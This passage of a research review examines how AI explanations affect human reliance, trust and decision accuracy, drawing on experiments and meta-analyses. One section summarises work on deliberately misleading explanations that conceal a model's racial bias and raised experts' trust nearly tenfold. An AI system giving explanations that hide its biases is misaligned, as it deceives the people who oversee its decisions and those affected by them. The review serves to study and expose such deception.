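- The baseline is 80. The ideal user would score this if she had to decide in advance to follow either the person or the AI every time.
- The benchmark is 90, her score when she can choose case by case.
- The real users score 82.
- The restricted benchmark is 88. Here the ideal user must accept the AI's answer as often as the real users do when the two answers differ, but she still chooses the best cases in which to accept it.

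The 10-point gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice. Real users gained two of these points. Another two were lost to accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely (reliance loss), and the remaining six to accepting it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap, giving 20% and 60%, to compare experiments.

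On this account, an explanation gives an ideal user no new information, because a program derives it from the case and the AI's answer, and she already uses both perfectly. An explanation can help real people only by bringing them closer to this ideal.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Compared with the AI's advice alone, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat more often than the ideal user would, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which a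 general warning to trust it less would not fix.

Another reanalysis covered a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The text classifier was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Even an ideal user who had the classifier's predictions would have gained little from people's judgments, so the experiment could hardly have shown that a person and an AI do better together, whatever explanation it tested.

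In the third experiment, from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues had lay people predict whether offenders would be rearrested, with advice from a statistical model. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the advice and people who saw it immediately. According to the reanalysis, answering first brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the model. Studies that record first answers may therefore make people's reliance look better than it would be in normal use.

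The main difficulty is estimating how well the ideal user would do. Almost every review or image is unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the ideal user learn from the same results that determine her score. This nearly gives her hindsight, so it may count some unavoidable mistakes as discrimination loss. They also ran a version that groups similar cases, which underestimates her performance instead, and report that their conclusions held. In practice, the two losses are not fully separate, because, as they acknowledge, a change that reduces one will probably affect the other.

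### Disagreement over definitions

Researchers don't agree on what "appropriate reliance" means. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in the 22 studies they reviewed, and the same decision can get a different label under each. Ten studies took the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's answer and the final decision. Another ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this influence is measured with odds ratios instead of proportions.

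| First answer → AI's answer → final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right → wrong → wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right → right → right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

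In the first row, the advice did exactly what it should, but the dominance view still calls the result a form of overreliance.

Formulas for overreliance vary as much as the labels, so the same doctor can get very different scores. The doctor who finished with 16 right answers ended up agreeing with two of the system's three wrong answers, so her overreliance on the traditional view is 67%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the two of those cases where she was right at first, which gives 50%. The formula in the review's appendix divides the one right answer she gave up by all seven initial disagreements, which gives 14%. A reader comparing "overreliance" across three papers could wrongly conclude that the doctors in them behaved very differently.

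Schemmer and colleagues use the two ratios to describe degrees of appropriateness, but reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where a person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither group in the hotel review experiment met that standard. Guo and colleagues define appropriate reliance as following the AI as often as the ideal user would, so someone can meet their definition and still follow it in the wrong cases.

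Final accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used by 16 studies. Thirteen studies measured overreliance, and only eight measured underreliance. If a study reports only overreliance, an explanation can look good simply because it makes people less likely to follow the AI, including when the AI is right.

The evidence behind these measures is also narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on lay people or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis add that nearly all the measures assume that there is a fixed right answer and that users either accept or reject the output, which rarely fits text from a generative model. A doctor who gets a draft treatment plan from a language model might keep most of it, correct one dose and delete a paragraph that another specialist would have kept. None of the ratios above can be used to score those edits.

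## When satisfaction and accuracy point to different explanations

Someone choosing between two explanations for the same system can ask users which they prefer or count the mistakes they make with each. Asking is much easier. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both methods with the same participants. Most participants preferred the explanation with which they accepted more wrong answers.

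### The nutrition experiments

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 75%, so it was wrong on 6 plates.

One kind of explanation showed photographs of four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake. On one plate, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a user who compared the plate with the four examples could see the error. Everyone who got explanations saw examples for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

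The first experiment used a proxy task in which participants saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. The analysis covered 183 people. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI help, 19 were in the AI-only condition and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer (proxy task) | Judging the fat content (real decision) |
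|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | Examples 3.55, lists 3.40 | Examples 3.44, lists 3.68 |
| Preferred by most | Examples (62%) | Lists (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with both | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake | Examples 40%, lists 41% | Examples 63%, lists 48% |

In the real decision, each question had two possible answers, so these figures mean that people accepted 37% of the AI's wrong recommendations with examples and 52% with lists. They accepted 78% and 81% of its correct recommendations, which is not a significant difference. From these averages, the signal detection formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.1 with examples and 0.8 with lists, and a response bias of about -0.2 and -0.5. With examples, people were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones and somewhat less ready to accept answers in general.

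A designer would have picked the lists based on the ratings from the real decision, but the examples if they had run only the proxy task. Picking the examples would have been partly luck, because accuracy on the proxy task did not show a difference between the two explanations.

People trusted the AI more with explanations than in the AI-only condition (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful, and were more accurate (74% against 68%). Ratings and accuracy were therefore both higher when people had an explanation, but the two measures differed on which explanation was better.

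The six-point gain is less certain than it looks from its p-value of .02. The AI-only condition had only 19 people, and the printed test statistic implies that the analysis treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as separate observations, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same significant results. Even with explanations, people did no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all 24 of the AI's recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how often people in the AI-only condition accepted wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether the lists increased overreliance or merely failed to reduce it.

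#### Why preferences reversed

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they preferred the examples because the ingredient lists were more demanding. People judging fat content can skip an explanation that looks demanding and accept the recommendation. They may also take a detailed list as a sign of competence. This is plausible, but Buçinca and colleagues report no effort ratings from the real decision that could confirm it.

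Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, as in the proxy task. They think that talking made participants reason more carefully, much like design features that force users to think before accepting advice. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for learning users' opinions of an interface, changes those opinions.

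In these sessions, unlike in the online experiment, participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, even though many of the 11 said that examples made mistakes easier to spot. Some didn't notice that the food in the four photographs differed from the food on the plate, and others thought it was similar enough. With so few people, this may be chance, but it is a reason not to conclude from one online experiment that examples generally protect against overreliance.

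### Explanations with nothing in them

Both explanations in the nutrition experiments contained information. People rating explanations should find it easier to distinguish an informative one from an empty one. Researchers call empty explanations "placebic", a term that comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. They showed that people often accept a reason that contains no information, at least when little is at stake. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones in *Beyond Satisfaction*. Actionable explanations give the user new information about how to reach the right answer.

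Participants chose the age at which each of several imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants saw each person's age, expected lifespan, marital status and basic benefit. The right answers came from a public online calculator, and the researchers wrote the explanations but presented them as an AI agent's.

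The 189 participants were in three groups of 63. All practised on 10 cases and saw the best filing age after each answer. One group got no explanation, and another got a placebic one, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third got an actionable explanation. For the same case, it was that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone was then tested on 10 new cases without explanations and offered a bonus for accuracy.

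| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had seen actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had seen placebic ones. Compared with people who had seen no explanations, their errors were not significantly smaller (p = .07), but they earned significantly larger bonuses (p = .04). People who had seen placebic explanations did no better than those who had seen none.

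Satisfaction with the agent did not reflect any of this. The two groups that had seen explanations gave nearly the same ratings, and a statistical test narrowly supported the conclusion that any true difference was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale (p = .048).

However, two of the three statements behind this score were about how much participants enjoyed the agent and working with it. People may enjoy a friendly agent equally whatever it tells them. Three other statements were about whether the explanations had helped, and the actionable group rated these somewhat higher. The difference was not significant (p = .09), but Shymanski and colleagues could not show that the ratings were equivalent either. A larger study with a questionnaire about the explanations' content might find that people do notice when an explanation is empty.

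The experiment's design also limits how far its results apply to decision support. Participants answered before they saw the best age and never had to accept or reject a recommendation. The experiment tested whether explanations teach people a task, which matters if a doctor or loan officer is supposed to improve with practice, but it didn't test whether people would catch a wrong recommendation.

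### Trust and the conversational assistant

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this by asking 306 people to decide whether 10 loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave a first answer, saw the prediction of a classifier trained on past loans, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose the applicants so that the classifier was right on 7 of the 10.

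Apart from the AI-only condition, four groups could explore five kinds of explanation, including the importance of each feature and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. One group used a dashboard with tabs, another used a chatbot with scripted options, and a third used a version of that chatbot that also referred back to the reasons for the user's first answer. The fourth group typed questions to an assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

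| | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only condition | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot with the user's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns use Schemmer and colleagues' ratios: how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right, and how often they kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong. When the AI contradicted a right answer, people kept their answer more than half the time in the AI-only condition, but only about one time in nine with the GPT-4 assistant. All the groups with explanations kept significantly fewer of these right answers than the AI-only group, and only the scripted chatbot significantly increased how often people corrected wrong ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly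 between groups, and every group scored below the classifier's 70%.

Each person saw only three wrong predictions, so these averages are imprecise. Because He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up and recruited it separately, part of its poor result could reflect different participants. But the drop in self-reliance also appears with the dashboard and both scripted chatbots, so it does not depend on the GPT-4 group.

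Trust ratings barely reflected this change. People who used the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people in the AI-only condition did. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in general trust or in ratings of the system's reliability. A hospital or bank that surveyed staff with these questions could easily miss that they had become much more willing to abandon correct answers.

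Differences between individuals were more informative. People who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its advice when it was right (a correlation of 0.15) and less likely to resist it when it was wrong (-0.20). When people's first answer differed from the AI's, trust had almost no relation to whether they ended up right (0.03). The first two correlations were stronger for ratings of how useful the explanations were (0.23 and -0.30). People who gave high ratings tended to be more willing to follow the AI in general, so they rejected correct advice less often and accepted wrong advice more often.

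Self-rated understanding was no better a guide to accuracy. People's belief that the explanations had improved their grasp of the important features was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.05). He et al. also measured this grasp directly, by comparing the three features that people named as most important with those that mattered most to the classifier. This score correlated positively with accuracy (0.33) but negatively with resistance to wrong advice (-0.30), perhaps because people who weigh an application as the classifier does tend to make the same mistakes.

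Trust ratings and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision entries had finished first or last, with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. They were less likely to follow the AI's suggestions than participants without explanations, but reported more trust in it. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, so the result is tentative.

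### Why ratings mislead

People are poor judges of how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. After learning to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it works, answered a question that required knowledge of its mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their scores were lower.

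Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, one cause may be that people feel they already know whatever they can easily look up or get from an AI. The illusion may also grow when they mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

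*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts make it work. Everyday language encourages this confusion, since someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. The first item of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on whether the user understands how the tool works, can be read either way, so a doctor who has learned where to click might agree with it strongly.

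Explanations of single answers make the mistake easy. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues pointed out in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) that such explanations typically give a simplified reason for each prediction and leave users to work out how the model behaves in general. A doctor who has seen ten sensible heat maps may feel that she knows how the system reads tumours, and still have no idea what it will do with a blurred image. Chromik and colleagues found that people without technical training rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. In their loan experiment, He and colleagues think, the same illusion caused the overreliance, but they didn't test this, for instance by asking participants to explain the classifier and then rate themselves again.

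The timing of a questionnaire therefore matters. Before a test, people rate a feeling of understanding they haven't yet had to test, whereas afterwards they may be rating their own results. In the Social Security study, participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Those who had done well rated both the practice section and the helpfulness of the explanations more highly. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that these ratings followed performance more closely than the quality of the explanations.

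#### When the explanation itself is misleading

A user may also reason well from an explanation that omits something important. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, start from the observation that an explanation can closely match a model's answers without revealing the model's biases. Suppose a bank's model uses applicants' race, in a city where race and postcode are closely linked. A set of rules about postcodes could reproduce nearly all the model's answers without mentioning race.

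Lakkaraju and Bastani developed a method for producing misleading explanations and tested them on experts in the field. According to Buçinca and colleagues' summary, participants trusted the same biased model almost 10 times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

These experts lost trust in the model when an explanation revealed the bias, which is what a good explanation should achieve. Unlike Rozenblit and Keil's participants, they did not misjudge their own understanding. But their trust depended on what the explanation contained, and they had no way of knowing what it had left out. Satisfaction ratings could not have revealed the omission, so someone would have had to compare the explanation with the model. The result also weakens a common defence of ratings, that experts give more reliable ones than lay people.

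#### How much explanations raise trust

Misleading explanations are an extreme case, and a tenfold difference is far from typical. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly of non-generative AI. They found an average correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, which accounts for roughly 4% of the differences in trust between people. They call the correlation both "moderate" and "weak", but it is weak by the scale in their paper.

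The studies' results also vary a lot around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation would range from about zero in some settings to almost 0.4 in others. This is unsurprising, since the studies used different systems, explanations and measures of trust.

The meta-analysis can't show whether the additional trust was deserved. A designer who adds explanations to increase users' trust can expect a small gain on average, but needs other evidence to judge whether that gain is desirable.

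### What ratings can still tell researchers

Some evidence supports using questionnaires to judge explanations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) found that people who rated explanations more highly also made more accurate decisions. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of imaginary people, with suggestions from a simulated agent that was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation, including decision trees, similar cases, counterfactuals and probability scores, and the eighth was an AI-only condition. Afterwards, everyone filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how clear and usable the explanations were.

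Questionnaire scores correlated with trust in the agent (0.56) and, weakly, with accuracy (0.15). Both correlations were statistically significant, but the one with accuracy has several possible explanations. Good explanations may have helped people answer correctly, or able participants may have found both the questions and the explanations easy. People may also have been rating their own success, because the screen showed the right answer and a running score after every question.

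The comparison between groups suggests that better explanations were not the main cause. Participants rated probability scores significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, but Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy or in how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. People in the AI-only condition also filled in the questionnaire, although they had seen no explanations, and averaged 158 out of 210, compared with 145 in the group with probability scores. The score therefore reflects, to some extent, a general impression of the agent.

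Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they make different comparisons. The correlations in Silva and colleagues' study and the Social Security study compare people with one another, and show that satisfied users tend to be somewhat more accurate. A designer needs to know whether changing the explanation makes users more accurate, and the nutrition experiment shows that this question can have a different answer. For example, if skilled doctors like every explanation better than unskilled doctors do, satisfaction and accuracy will be correlated in every hospital, even if the most popular explanation leads to the least accurate decisions.

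Low ratings can still be a useful warning. Despite their criticism, Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and its explanations. Participants in an experiment have to look at the screen, but a doctor with a full waiting room can ignore a heat map she finds tiresome, and then she gets no benefit from it, even if it halved overreliance in a laboratory. None of the experiments in this section followed people long enough to show whether satisfied users keep using a system, so the link between satisfaction and adoption is a reasonable guess.

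Satisfaction may also matter for learning, since people who find explanations tedious may stop practising. The Social Security study shows why satisfaction can't be the only measure. People were as satisfied with the agent that gave empty explanations as with the one that gave informative ones, but they made larger errors in the test after the empty explanations.

Unlike the doctor or loan officer, a person who wants to contest a decision has no recommendation to accept or reject, because someone else has already decided. Atf and Lewis stress that people affected by a model's output should be able to understand it and, if necessary, challenge it. Whether a rejected loan applicant feels that the bank has explained its decision is therefore closer to the purpose of the explanation than user satisfaction is in decision support, and the bank has good reason to ask her. But she also needs to be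 able to find any mistake. The kind of explanation Lakkaraju and Bastani tested could satisfy her that her postcode was the reason and leave her unaware that she had grounds for a discrimination complaint.

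## Whether explanations improve decisions beyond the AI's answer alone

Dozens of experiments have tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Explanations helped in some experiments and made no difference or did harm in others. A meta-analysis averages such results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 papers.

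### A small average gain

Haag included only studies in which people made the real decision themselves and a separate control group had either no AI help or the AI's answer alone. The explanations had to highlight features, show examples or describe counterfactuals, and people had to see them during the task. Haag excluded proxy tasks in which participants predict the AI's answer, experiments that gave the same people several kinds of support, and decisions that couldn't be scored as simply right or wrong. Haag also excluded eight papers whose authors didn't reply to a request for missing standard deviations.

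Since the studies used different tasks, Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations} - \text{average accuracy in the control group}}{\text{standard deviation of people's accuracy}}$$

A value of 1 means that explanations raised average accuracy by one standard deviation. (The exact formula also includes a small correction for studies with few participants.)

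| | Explained AI against no AI | Explained AI against the AI-only condition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Comparisons | 38 | 68 |
| Average effect | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The confidence interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, as it did in one of the experiments described below, people given the AI's answer with an explanation would be almost 6 points more accurate than people without AI, but only 1 point more accurate than people given the answer alone. Even at the upper end of the interval, 0.16, the gain over the answer alone would be less than 2 points.

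The average effect of 0.09 is only just statistically significant (p = .02). Haag's 68 comparisons come from at most 33 studies, so many share a task, an AI and a research team. Haag split the control groups so that no participant was counted twice, but otherwise appears to treat the comparisons as independent. This probably makes the confidence interval too narrow, and a slightly wider one would include zero.

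About half of the variation between the 68 comparisons reflects real differences rather than chance. Much of it comes from five unusual comparisons, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. Haag's choices about what to include also matter. For example, Haag used only part of the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, including the explanations that showed similar plates but not the ingredient lists. People accepted more of the AI's mistakes with the ingredient lists.

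Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) covered nine papers in an earlier synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. It found that explained AI improved performance overall, but that explanations had no effect compared with AI predictions alone. This is mostly compatible with Haag's result, because Haag describes the 2022 estimate as similarly small, and nine papers are too few to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

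### Study quality and types of explanation

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Typical problems were an unclear method of assigning people to groups and the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun.

| Explained AI against the AI-only condition | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
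|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | -0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | -0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Highlighted features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | -0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | -0.02 | -0.26 to 0.21 |

The benefit of explanations is largest in the least reliable studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average benefit falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = .06). Haag concludes that the true contribution of explanations is probably even smaller than 0.09.

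This pattern is suggestive but less certain than it looks. Only four studies were in the high-risk group. For the studies with some concerns, Haag reports a p-value of .02 and an interval that includes zero, which can't both be right. Haag was also lenient in rating a study as low-risk if its only problem was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance. Without such a plan, researchers can try several analyses and report the most flattering one, so the true effect could be even smaller than the 0.05 found in the low-risk group.

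The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = .49). Highlighting features was the only type that had a significant effect by itself, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are so wide that each could be better than highlighting or harmful. Haag's conclusion that type doesn't systematically affect performance is therefore too strong. The counterfactual category also includes "anchor" rules, which are the reverse of counterfactuals: they state what would have to stay the same for the AI to keep its answer.

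Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. A doctor who has to name a tumour quickly may gain nothing from imagining how the image could have been different, while a student learning to recognise tumours might benefit. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't measure how well explanations fit their tasks.

### Accepting more right answers and more wrong ones

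An average effect near zero can mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations helped on some cases and hurt on others. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found signs of both a benefit and a harm in a large online experiment. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed part of that experiment.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, and about 100 people completed each version. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with 50 Amazon book reviews, and others answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The AI was a trained language classifier. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions. For the review tasks, they also paid a bonus for scores too high to reach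 by accepting every AI recommendation.

One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. The experiment therefore measured what explanations add to a recommendation that already has a confidence score, which is a harder test than comparing them with a recommendation alone. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighting on influential words, chosen either by the program LIME or by a person. For the law questions, one of the researchers adapted short written arguments from a preparation book and wrote others for the wrong options.

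Adding explanations to the AI's recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted text supporting the recommended answer. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, even without explanations.

On the beer reviews, as on the law questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, reasons for the recommended answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The main text gives no significance tests for this split, so its exact size is uncertain. But even a fairly small harm could cancel the benefit. The AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so if highlighting raised people's accuracy by 2 points on the 42 and lowered it by 10.5 points on the 8, their overall score would stay the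 same.

The written comments suggest why highlighting helped people catch so few errors. In a sample of 409 comments coded by Bansal and colleagues, 138 people said they had used the explanations. Only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 had used the highlighting to read faster. Someone who skims the highlighted words may miss a sentence at the end that reverses the verdict.

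The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlighting were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could classify these reviews correctly by themselves. Participants saw the right answer after each decision, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and become wary. In the comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions. A doctor who learns the true diagnosis weeks later, or never, has less chance to adjust in this way.

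Haag's appendix describes this experiment as having found that explanations improved performance compared with AI-only support. Bansal and colleagues report no such gain.

### A three-way comparison

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues used a simpler design with all three necessary groups in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). They recruited 300 people online. Half predicted whether people in US census data had a high income, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a trained classifier's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor rule. An anchor rule gives the details that were enough for the prediction, whatever the other details were. For example, these might be a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions.

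Each participant judged 50 cases. The AI was right on about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases. On the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction did better than people working alone (p < .01), and so did people who also saw a rule (p < .001). Adding the rule to the prediction made no significant difference (p = .28). On the reoffending task, the three groups didn't differ significantly. People working alone were right on about 64% of those cases, so an AI that was right on 69% could not have helped them much.

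Participants followed the AI more often when it was right, so they could to some extent tell its good predictions from its bad ones. The rules did not significantly change this. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help scored higher than the AI on the same cases. Ten of them had seen predictions alone and four had seen rules. These numbers are small, but they give no reason to think that the rules helped people improve on the AI.

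Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that extra information, even when relevant, may not help because people can process only so much. But overload might be expected to slow decisions, and participants given rules did not take noticeably longer to answer than those without them. Perhaps many participants barely read the rules.

The researchers also argue that a lack of statistical power doesn't explain the result. That is true for a medium-sized effect, which they had planned the experiment to detect, but not for one as small as Haag's average. An experiment with 50 people in each group would detect a true effect of 0.09 only about 7% of the time.

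### Separating the answer from its explanation

Another way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to show it after the answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. The students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. They then saw an explanation and could revise once more. For half of the session, the AI was the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the explanation was its own written rationale. For the other half, it was a network trained on such puzzles, and the explanation was a heat map of the regions that had influenced its answer.

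| | Before the AI's answer | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy by almost 13 points. The explanation that followed didn't raise it further, but it made them significantly more confident (p = .010). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was about 34% both before and after the explanation.

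No students answered a third time without seeing an explanation, so part of the extra confidence may have come from having more time to think. People who have already answered twice may also be reluctant to change their minds again. The students believed that the AI was right about 76% of the time because the screen gave that figure, but the percentages in the appendix imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 trials analysed there, or 52%.

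In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues avoided the repeated answers. They divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student 10 puzzles, of which the AI solved 6 correctly. Students without AI help scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding written rationales, heat maps or probabilities for each option did not significantly change scores compared with showing the AI's answer alone. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

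### Job applicants and misleading scores

In many real decisions, people can adjust an AI's answer as well as accept or reject it. A recruiter who sees a suitability score of 50 out of 100, for example, can settle on 60. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues studied decisions of this kind, which Haag's rules exclude, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026). In 2022, they asked 218 people to rate six job applicants in an online study aimed at people interested in human resources. Everyone saw the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's ratings, which were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the ratings.

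Participants moved further from the inaccurate ratings than from the accurate ones, so they noticed that something was wrong. Explanations made little difference to how closely they followed the accurate ratings, but people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who didn't. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, that explanations would prompt participants to correct inaccurate ratings by showing them where the algorithm's reading of a CV clashed with the CV itself.

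Of these experiments, this one provides the clearest evidence on harm, because it deliberately included both accurate and inaccurate outputs and its comparison group saw the same ratings without explanations. But each person saw only three inaccurate ratings, all of them too low. An explanation for a rating that was too high might have a different effect, for example if it drew attention to a qualification that the applicant doesn't have.

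The researchers' account of the psychology is less certain than the behavioural result. They propose that people correct a rating when it violates their expectations, but they made this idea central to their model only while writing the paper, and they acknowledge that this departs from their preregistered plan.

### Evidence from medicine

Most of these participants were students or people doing paid tasks online. Doctors know much more about their cases, so they might more easily notice when a heat map marks the wrong part of an image, but they might also have less to learn from it. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to expert users in fields such as medical diagnosis.

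Published results from medicine look more favourable at first sight. A 2026 review of explanations for medical-imaging AI classified 24 of 33 assessments of trust and 23 of 34 assessments of decisions as positive. Only four of the decision assessments showed no effect. That is a much higher success rate than an average effect of 0.09 would suggest.

Only assessments with an AI-only condition are comparable with Haag's 0.09, and the others should be compared with the 0.52. The totals don't show how many of the 23 had an AI-only condition. Counting positive results also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. The tally is therefore consistent with explanations helping doctors a great deal or not at all.

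People can make better predictions with explained AI than on their own, yet still do worse than the AI alone. This happened in an older medical experiment that Bansal and colleagues list in their survey of earlier work. People predicted hypoxaemia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood. The score was the probability of ranking a case with hypoxaemia above a case without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. People scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with explained AI, but the AI alone scored 0.81, so they would have scored higher by copying its predictions.

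### How experiments produce apparent gains

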